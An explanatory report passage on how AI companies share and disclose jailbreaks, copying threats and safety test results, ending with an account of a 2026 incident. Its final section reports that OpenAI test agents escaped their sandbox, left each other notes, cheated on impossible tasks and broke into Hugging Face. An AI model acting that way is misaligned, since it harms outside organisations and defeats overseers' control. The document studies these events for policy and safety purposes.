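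The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but much less reason to withhold the totals. Attackers would gain little from learning that members had exchanged, say, forty reports and fixed thirty of the flaws within a week. A count alone could mislead, however, because forty trivial jailbreaks matter less than one that yields working instructions for a weapon. Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should prioritize meaningful information over volume. A better measure would be how long members typically take to fix serious jailbreaks after they are reported. The Forum's proposed grading scale could define "serious".

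In May, the Frontier Model Forum promised to share more in the coming months about what it had learned. By September, its *Publications* page listed nothing newer on the subject.

### Who is outside

The same page lists Amazon and Meta as joining in May 2024 and no new members since. Non-members include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Mistral AI, Cohere and Nvidia, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. In February the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this, and by September it had not announced a pilot.

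The gap matters because attackers can choose which model to use. After Larkfield suspends its customer's account, the customer can take the same jailbreak to a company that has never heard of it. But every new member adds people who could leak a working attack. A warning may also do less good at a company that lets people download its models, since the company can fix the next version but can't recall copies already in use.

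Some companies outside the Forum have joined a newer pledge. In November 2026, ten AI companies and six governments backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, which include Mistral, Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised, among other things, to provide early warnings. Google and Meta, both members of the Forum, had not signed. It is not yet clear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

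### The model-copying case

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect rivals, mainly Chinese companies, that copied their models by querying them on a large scale. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

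The copying method is called *distillation*. A developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. The student gains many of the teacher's abilities at a much lower cost. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. US companies call it *adversarial distillation* when someone distills another company's model without permission and in breach of that company's terms of service.

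A company may struggle to spot this alone. A copier could spread its questions over hundreds of accounts at three companies, so no account looked suspicious. If the companies compared network addresses, timing and the wording of the questions, they might see that the accounts were linked.

Meserole argued to Congress that stopping this matters for safety because the student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. A foreign government could use the copied abilities to attack American targets, and if whoever copied them releases the model openly, criminals can use it without any filters.

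The companies also have a commercial motive. Hindustan Times reports that they fear cheaper imitations will take their customers. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to a person who described the findings anonymously.

The exchange probably protected both the public and the companies' revenue. Outsiders can't separate these purposes by looking at the companies' actions, because blocking a copier's account serves both. The safety argument is strongest when the copier is after dangerous abilities. Someone who copies a model's skill at summarising contracts may cost its developer money, but hardly endangers anyone. It would help to know whether the companies concentrated on accounts asking about subjects such as biology and hacking, or on the accounts that most threatened their sales, but they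 have not said. They also had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation, which would help in judging how much danger the sharing could prevent.

Distillation is arguably covered by the Forum's agreement, since the "threats" category includes unauthorised access to models. But the condition that members use the information only for safety and security is hard to apply to distillation, because a company could honestly record a block as a security measure and still welcome the harm to a competitor.

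The companies also raised the subject publicly. Meserole cites a letter to Congress from OpenAI and a report from Google, both dated 12 February 2026, and a post by Anthropic from 23 February. The Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation the same day. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting its model's abilities. The public documents could help persuade lawmakers that the problem was real, while companies could privately share the technical traces needed to identify customers who were copying their models.

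Even so, the companies shared less than they might have. According to Hindustan Times, they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed them to tell each other.

### What competitors may discuss

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, for example by fixing prices or limiting output. Competitors may talk to each other, but the information they exchange and the agreements they make can put them at legal risk.

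In 2014, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), issued a joint statement on sharing cybersecurity information. As Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, the agencies considered properly designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information includes the traces of an attack and the measures that stop it. The agencies distinguished it from competitively sensitive information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

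By that standard, Larkfield would run little risk by sending its jailbreak text and a description of the filter that blocks it. It should leave out what the customer was paying. It would be much riskier to propose that all three companies delay their next models until they had fixed the flaw.

Other cases are less clear. A warning about what an unreleased model can do might also reveal when its developer plans to release it, so capabilities of concern may be the hardest of the Forum's three categories to share safely. In the copying case, a list of suspicious network addresses is technical information, but if three companies agreed never to serve a particular Chinese developer, a court might see a boycott of a competitor. Mondaq advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly and to keep making their own decisions, which here would mean each deciding for itself whom to block.

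An antitrust lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 concerns the more dangerous kind of cooperation. Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying users. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him.

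The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their complaint, as reported, isn't about exchanging technical warnings either, so a victory for them would not by itself make it illegal to share a jailbreak. But it could make companies more cautious about what they tell each other, and three of the four defendants belong to the Forum. A court would first have to decide whether public replies to an essay amount to an agreement.

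Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem. In the essay, he asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

Agreeing to slow down together and sharing technical warnings may require different legal protections. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown carries significant risk, since a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing legal protections, such as a US law on joint research, would cover it only in part. Sharing technical warnings carries much less legal risk, and companies could do it without waiting for Congress.

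Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a broad antitrust exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The term "moat-digging" comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

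This should reassure a company that wants to share a jailbreak, though an official's opinion protects it less than a statute would. Private plaintiffs can sue over conduct that the agencies would not challenge. According to Mondaq, the Department of Justice was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a planned collaboration. It would make sense to request a review of the Forum's exchanges on model copying, since uncertainty has held them back.

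The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, does not seem to change any of this. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its terms include internal controls and an external auditor for each company. A voluntary accord can't exempt companies from a statute or stop their customers from suing. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still left open whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs special protection.

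### Sharing through the government

Companies can also voluntarily send threat information to the government. CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. According to CISA, the playbook explains how to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with it. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape it in two scenario-based exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

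This route is open to many organisations that the Forum leaves out. Larkfield's business customers could use it if they noticed the jailbreak in their own products. But a company that sends information to an agency may worry about who else will see it. Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on when the public could obtain material that companies had volunteered. He also said that many frontier developers already have their own voluntary channels to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department.

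The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for something more permanent, an information sharing and analysis center for AI security threats (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would create it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology, since the others each serve a sector such as water or finance. AI companies would probably use it to exchange information about threats and to brief the government, which could then warn businesses and infrastructure operators.

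Progress has been slow. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was still circulating within the government, that several options were open and that there was no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he did not want the center to be too similar to what private companies might already have. He also worried that if the government got the design wrong, the industry would build a parallel group later. His remarks appear to be the latest public statement on the plan.

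In July, the White House launched a separate clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. AI developers and operators of essential services will use it to coordinate work on software flaws that advanced AI models discover. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that engineers from industry and government will decide which flaws matter most and fix them. Reuters, in *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, adds that developers of open-source AI models are taking part, though officials would not name them. Gold Eagle does not obviously replace the AI-ISAC, because it handles flaws that AI finds in other software, whereas Larkfield's jailbreak is a flaw in the AI model itself.

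Some people doubt that the AI-ISAC is needed. The IT-ISAC, the existing center for information technology companies, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created separate centers for phishing or malware. Existing centers look at all the threats to their members together and know how those threats affect a particular sector. Several already discuss AI, and nothing prevents the government from sending them its intelligence today. Meserole agrees that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution.

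Both run organisations whose work a new center could duplicate, so they have an interest in the answer. But they seem right about speed, since the government had only a draft memo more than six months after announcing its plan.

IT-ISAC's argument is more convincing for attacks that use AI than for attacks on AI. A hospital can defend itself against a phishing email written by a model much as it would against any other. A jailbreak of a frontier model is mainly a problem for the few companies that can repair it, and most of the largest American ones already belong to the Forum. The harder task is to connect AI companies with the organizations that AI could be used to attack. If Larkfield found that its new model could break into the control systems of power stations, the electricity companies would need to know, but they are not members of the Forum. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman,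 2026) proposes another new institution, an "AI threat fusion center". A formal link between the Forum and the existing centers might connect the two groups sooner. The Forum said in May that it wanted its sharing to work alongside existing schemes and was exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

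## When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

Private channels leave out start-ups, business customers and the public, some of whom could protect themselves if they knew more. A company that keeps a warning within a small group therefore needs reason to think that publishing it would do more harm than good. The main arguments come from a philosopher, a law professor and two researchers on AI governance. They reason from general principles and measure very little, so their work is more useful for identifying what a company would need to know than for deciding a particular case.

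### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the term "information hazard" its usual definition and sorted the hazards by what spreads. A *data hazard* comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs. For example, once one country had shown that an atomic bomb was possible, others knew that the effort could succeed. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people towards facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and can't tell which are worth trying, so a defender who publishes a list of the worst weaknesses does part of the attacker's search.

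Larkfield's jailbreak could create all three hazards. The text of the jailbreak is a data hazard. The observation that a long invented dialogue can hide a request is an idea hazard, and a headline about chatbots and toxins is an attention hazard. If Larkfield cuts the text from its postmortem, it removes only the data hazard.

Withholding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, just as banning a book often brings it more readers. A conspicuous gap in a safety report could have the same effect.

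Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms without weighing them against the benefits of information. He thinks the best response is often to ignore the hazard, because the benefits may be much larger. His paper therefore can't justify withholding anything without a further argument about how likely and serious the harm is.

Some arguments for secrecy assume that attackers lack ideas, and this is their weakest premise. If a would-be poisoner lacks laboratory skill, materials or nerve, drawing attention to a dangerous idea (an "attention hazard") adds little danger. Attention hazards probably matter more in hacking, where someone can try an idea within minutes, than in biology, where trying one may take months and a laboratory.

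### How much attackers learn by trying

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system gets stronger when outsiders can inspect it. Soldiers in the Second World War heard that loose lips sink ships. Swire argued that either can be right, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. That gives four cases:

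| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

A jailbreak that everyone knows belongs in the public domain, while a new one belongs under information sharing because attackers and defenders both badly want it. The rules Larkfield uses to flag suspicious customers are closer to a military secret, since attackers would learn from them what to avoid and a company with different customers might have little use for them.

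Swire thought that secrecy usually protects a computer system less well than it protects a fort. He explained why in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), with the example of a pit covered in leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but if that trespasser survives or has friends watching, the next one walks around it. An attacker can easily probe a firewall or mass-market software again and again and post the results online, so a weakness doesn't stay hidden for long. A defender can keep some advantage by adding new hidden defenses at unpredictable times.

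Trespassers can come and go without learning that a hidden camera exists, so Swire expected secrecy to help surveillance more than it helps other defences.

The distinction applies well to AI models. Anyone with an account can send a model thousands of versions of a request and see which ones it refuses, so hiding how the real-time filters work gives a company only limited protection. Hiding how it monitors conversations afterwards protects it more, although customers learn something about the monitoring when the company suspends their accounts. Anthropic's plan to leave fake model weights as bait for intruders also depends on secrecy. The company could reveal that it used bait without weakening this defence much, as long as it didn't say where the bait was.

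Swire also argued that disclosure does more good when there are many defenders, when nobody can reach them privately, and when nobody can order them to put a defence in place. Only a few developers can repair a frontier model, and they are easy to reach, but thousands of businesses that build products on those models are hard to reach. On this reasoning, Larkfield should send the text of its jailbreak to developers privately and might still need to warn businesses publicly.

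The model's weakest premise is that a defender can estimate how much attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure*, a blog post about a draft of the paper, Shostack argued that this is harder than Swire allowed. He warned that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions, for instance by assuming that attackers need weeks to work something out. He also pointed out that information moves through an underground market whose quality is hard to judge. In a reply below the post, Swire agreed that the estimate is often difficult. A company that publishes a report about a jailbreak can't count the people who already had it.

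### Why AI research may differ from software flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that this should not be assumed of AI research. They thought AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from computer security without checking whether those views fit AI.

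Their argument depends on whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, perhaps by discovering it themselves, whether they can understand and use it, and whether an adequate defence exists and can reach everyone who needs it. The first two factors together suggest that publication adds the most danger by reaching people who are skilled enough to use a finding but would not have discovered it themselves. AI may be enlarging that group, since a model can explain a technical paper to someone who could not otherwise follow it, though it can do the same for defenders.

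Software does well on the last factor because a vendor can write a fix and send it to every customer. But if a researcher publishes a better way to imitate voices, criminals could use it to impersonate a relative on the phone, and nobody can send a fix to everyone who might get such a call. People could learn to be suspicious, or banks could change how they confirm payments, but that might take years.

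This argument is weakest when it depends on predicting whether a defence will be found. Publication can lead to a defence by prompting more people to work on the problem, so the lack of one today does not show that none will be found. Shevlane and Dafoe also wrote about scientific research, and much of what AI companies now withhold is narrower. A jailbreak of a particular model is in some ways closer to a software flaw than to a new voice-imitation method, because a known company is responsible for the model and can change it. Their warning against assuming that openness helps still applies, but assuming that it harms would be just as hasty.

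### A worked comparison

The factors fit into a simple comparison, offered here as an illustration. The gain from publishing is

N × f × b

where N is the number of defenders who do not yet have the information, f is the share of them who can act on it in time, and b is the harm that each of those averts. The loss is

M × (1 − k) × h

where M is the number of attackers who read it, k is the share who already know it, and h is the harm that each of the others adds. The numbers below are invented, and they measure harm in arbitrary points.

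| What Larkfield releases | N | f | b | Gain | M | k | h | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreak, to everyone | 200 | 0.1 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 800 |
| Working jailbreak, to five developers | 5 | 0.8 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 8 |
| Summary biology test score, to everyone | 50 | 0.2 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Incident timeline, to everyone | 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.005 | 5 |

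If Larkfield publishes the jailbreak, it will reach 200 developers and businesses, but only 20 of them can respond before attackers start using it. A thousand attackers will also read it, and 800 of them will learn something new, so publishing would help attackers more than defenders.

Sharing the text only with members cuts the number of defenders who receive it (N) from 200 to 5, and the number of attackers (M) from 1,000 to 10. The figure of 10 allows for leaks and is equivalent to a one percent chance that the text reaches all 1,000 attackers. The five developers are large and well staffed, so four of them act in time, and each protects many users. Those four account for 160 of the 200 points that publication would have gained. The other 40 would have come from 16 smaller organisations, which now get no warning. Larkfield therefore gives up a fifth of the gain from publishing but avoids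 99 percent of the loss.

This result depends on the guess that only a fifth of attackers already have the jailbreak. If the other numbers stay the same, publishing does as much good as harm when that share, k, reaches 0.8, and more good than harm above that. A company that finds the jailbreak already posted on a popular forum therefore has much less reason to keep quiet, provided that some defenders still haven't seen it. But if k is hard to estimate, as Shostack's criticism implies, a company could publish when it should have kept quiet, or keep quiet when it should have published.

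The biology score gives attackers little new information, because most of them already know that AI models can answer questions about biology. The remaining risk is mainly an attention hazard. The score helps agencies and other developers decide where to strengthen their own tests and safeguards. But if it showed that a particular model was unusually dangerous and poorly guarded, h might rise from 0.1 to 1, and the loss would then be 100, twice the gain.

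The incident timeline gives the dates when Larkfield discovered the jailbreak, repaired its filter and told its customers, but it doesn't describe the technique. None of the attackers knew these dates, but they can do little with them. Defenders also gain only modestly, perhaps by learning how long a repair takes.

An estimate of average harm can miss rare but extreme outcomes. If publishing the jailbreak also created a one percent chance that a single reader caused harm worth 100,000 points, the expected loss would grow by 1,000, more than the entire loss in the first row. Nobody can estimate such a small chance with confidence. The possibility of extreme harm is a reason for particular caution with biological weapons, but it can also become an excuse for secrecy, since someone can imagine a remote catastrophe for almost any fact.

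The formula leaves out accountability. The timeline scores only 15 points overall, although it may be the document that reveals a manager's decision to delay the repair. Its main benefit would come later, if customers, regulators or the company's own board read it and demanded better conduct. A company that used the formula alone could conclude that its most revealing documents were hardly worth publishing.

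### When a repair does not end the danger

Repairing a weakness should lower h, so it often makes sense for a company to share the weakness privately first and publish it later. Software companies have done this for decades, but the method is harder to apply to AI models. A later section covers the evidence from software.

Some weaknesses have no complete fix. Programmers can often find and correct the lines of code that cause a software flaw, but a model's behavior comes from an enormous set of numbers adjusted together in training, and engineers usually can't identify which ones allow a jailbreak. They can train the model on examples of the attack or add a filter, but attackers can then look for a variation that still works. Because these repairs only make attacks succeed less often, the published text of a jailbreak remains a useful starting point for attackers, and for other defenders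 as well. Before publishing, a company could test many variations on the repaired model and measure how often they succeed, which would tell it more than testing the original text alone.

One attack may also work on several companies' models, perhaps because developers use similar training methods and overlapping data. Publishing it can then warn more defenders, but it also gives attackers more models to target. The company that found the jailbreak therefore can't decide when to publish based only on when its own model is fixed. If Larkfield published as soon as its filter worked, it would expose the two competitors whose models had the same weakness.

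A waiting period before publication gives the operator of an online service time to fix a vulnerability, but a developer can't recall downloaded copies of a model, so those will be just as vulnerable when the period ends. However, someone who has the weights can often remove the safeguards by training the model further, and so has less need of a jailbreak. Publishing a jailbreak may therefore add less danger than it first seems to, even though the downloaded copies can't be fixed.

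### Published tests can stop working

Publishing a test can do damage without helping any attacker. Developers train models on vast amounts of web text, which can include published tests and their answers. Researchers call this *contamination*.

Suppose a model can answer half the questions on a 200-question test without having seen them before, so it should score 50 percent. If its training data included a representative 100 of the questions and it memorised the answers, it would get those 100 right and half of the rest, for a total of 150, or 75 percent. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the inflated score could cause a false alarm. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, memorised answers could make the model look safer than it is, which is worse.

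Testers can reduce the problem by publishing a few sample questions and keeping the rest private, or by writing new questions regularly. Some put a distinctive string of characters in their files so that developers can exclude them from training data. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody copies the questions without it.

A private test stays useful for longer, but readers have to trust whoever runs it because they can't check whether the questions are good or the marking is correct. Outside evaluators can check both under a confidentiality agreement, so concern about contamination doesn't justify keeping the questions from everyone. It also doesn't justify hiding the score, the number of questions or the marking method, since none of these would help a model memorise answers.

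### The Forum's tiers for biology tests

Companies can release some information and withhold the rest. In *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* (Farber, 2004), a mailing-list message, David Byrden objected to Swire's paper on the grounds that supporters of disclosure had never wanted to reveal every detail. AI companies' most developed attempt to separate what to publish from what to withhold is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published on 18 March 2025, ten days before the Forum announced its information-sharing agreement.

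The tiers reflect the member companies' preliminary thinking about tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. The cautious default is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

| Tier | Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, main findings, limitations |
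| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for drawing out a model's abilities |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private test sets |

A threat model describes who might attack and how. Publishing a complete one would come close to publishing an attack plan, so the Forum would keep the most severe ones mostly private, even within trusted networks.

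Suppose Larkfield followed the tiers in its next system card. It would say that it had tested whether the model could help people correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, and it would specify whether the test used automated questions or human participants. It would describe any participants' training in biology and report the results. It would print one sample question but might black out the name of the virus. If the test was already public, it would give the method and results in full. It would leave out the detailed threat model and any specific way of getting past the safeguards. Readers could judge whether the test was broadly sensible, but they couldn't repeat it if it was private.

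Anthropic published an "external-facing version" of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. If it removed material from an internal version, readers can't tell whether that material was dangerous detail, trade secrets or something else.

For several categories of information, the Forum's advice on publishing depends on the results. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but not if this would single out a model with a serious unrepaired weakness. The same applies to the main findings. The reasoning is sound, since it is safer to publish that a model knows nothing useful than that it knows a great deal. But the public then learns least when the results are most alarming. And if companies usually name the model, readers may suspect a weakness when a report leaves the name out.

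The Forum reports that some experts want a higher standard of openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the details should reveal little that an attacker can use. Outsiders need those details to judge whether the company tested hard enough, because it is often unclear whether a low score reflects a harmless model or a weak test. But when a model crosses a threshold, the Forum says researchers may choose to publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

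Experts also disagreed about whether companies should publish their techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Many thought they should, but not enough agreed for the techniques to be put in the first tier. As a compromise, a company might publish how many hours its testers spent on this work, or say that the model had access to outside tools, without describing the exact set-up.

In its third tier, the Forum says that specific weaknesses should not go even to trusted networks, which is in slight tension with the later agreement, under which its members have shared collections of jailbreaks. The two are compatible if a weakness in one model is likely to affect the others, because the Forum allows private disclosure to people who need the information to make a decision. It also allows wider sharing once a company has repaired the weakness, or after a set time, such as 12 months. If a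 weakness has no complete fix after a year, the time condition could allow wider sharing while the repair condition does not.

### Telling a hazard from an embarrassment

A company can use the term "information hazard" to protect itself. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes the *embarrassment hazard*, the risk that people suffer distress or reputational damage when facts about them come out. He notes that embarrassment can cost a firm billions of dollars. By his definition, a company could truthfully call an unflattering postmortem hazardous even if it would not help an attacker.

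Fear of embarrassment can also make people less candid. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings. Engineers might likewise write less candid reports if they expected every draft to be published. That is a reason for a company to keep drafts and staff names private, but it can still publish what went wrong.

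Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Swire made a similar argument from economics in a 2001 draft, which said that companies with monopoly power, and government agencies, tend to hide more about their systems than is best for society. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A company may have both motives at once, so a commercial motive doesn't prove that the danger is invented.

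Asking experts may not settle whether a fact is dangerous. In *Protecting Sensitive Information*, Boyd (2011) proposed that scientists and journalists voluntarily withhold sensitive material as a civic duty, but he called the unresolved question of what is harmful perhaps the greatest obstacle to his proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information* also says that it is often impossible to say definitively that something is hazardous.

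If publishing information would be dangerous, someone at the company should be able to say, at least in general terms, who would misuse it and what it would let them do. Larkfield could easily explain this for the text of its jailbreak, but it would struggle to do so for the date on which one of its own testers first gave a warning.

A company that withholds information because it is worried about attackers should be willing to publish once a repair works or the method is widely known. If it keeps finding new reasons to wait, embarrassment becomes a more likely explanation for the delay, though a weakness without a complete fix could justify waiting a long time.

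It would also be revealing if a company published detailed methods whenever its models did well but called the same kind of detail hazardous whenever they did badly. The Forum's tiers permit some of this for good reasons, so the pattern is hard to interpret. A company could remove much of the doubt by deciding before a test which details it would publish for each possible result. It could also show the full document to an outside evaluator bound to secrecy, and fear of attackers would be a poor reason to refuse.

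Some disclosures both embarrass a company and help attackers. If Larkfield published which kind of text its filter ignored, it would be admitting a mistake and telling attackers how to get past the filter. It could admit the mistake without naming the kind of text.

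## What did published accounts of the 2026 AI agent incidents show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outsiders all published accounts of the attack, so readers can compare them and see how OpenAI's changed over five weeks. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into other organisations months earlier.

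### The first notices

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's production network, reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials. The company did not know which model powered the agents. It had closed the security holes, begun replacing credentials and told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

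In the notice, Hugging Face also advised other companies to have an AI model they can run on their own machines ready before an attack. It had tried to use the leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands. It used GLM-5.2 instead, which it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its staff found agents misbehaving inside its research network after an alert on 19 July. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in evidence from that break-in. OpenAI therefore learned that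 it was responsible by asking for help with what looked like a separate problem, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that models taking a test of hacking skill had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and had then broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities.

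The notice came quickly, and its basic account has held up. But it did not mention that hundreds of agents had worked together, or that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May. It also described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a joint report the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the joint report was 91.

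Both describe a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but the agents shared a server that supplied software packages. Some tasks had no legitimate solution. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and started leaving each other notes on the server. They got onto the internet through flaws in the server, found credentials that people had accidentally exposed, and used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

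OpenAI had the most complete access, including to its own training records, and outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. The most valuable part of its report is what OpenAI admits about the weeks before the attack.

Agents started leaving notes on the package server during training in May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet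 the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue, or who decided that two days of repairs were enough to restart. It says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. Security practitioners quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also thought that broader questions about standards and governance remained open.

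The report gives more detail about training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. For example, one agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it and was rewarded for the copy. Probing of off-limits systems also became more common during one of the main model's training runs. OpenAI also found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks helped cause the trouble, although hard tasks also keep agents running longer, which gives them more time to find the board.

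OpenAI's claims about its safeguards are harder to judge. It says the instructions and software set-up of its commercial products can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems, but this result comes from preliminary experiments. It also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, though OpenAI had already studied that attack closely. A page might not have been enough anyway, since people received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it now expects teams to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

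### What the outsiders could check

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed on seven questions about which models took part and how the agents behaved. The terms excluded safeguards, the training that produced the behavior, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

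OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether the cuts mattered, and they wrote that "except where explicitly noted", OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The noted cuts include some context about how OpenAI trained the main model. OpenAI also limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Readers can't see what is missing, but they have an outsider's word on how much it matters, whereas for cuts to Anthropic's Risk Reports they have only the company's word.

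Repeated access gave the investigators a much fuller set of transcripts. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts that its staff had found by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them almost 1,200, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test the new collection, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

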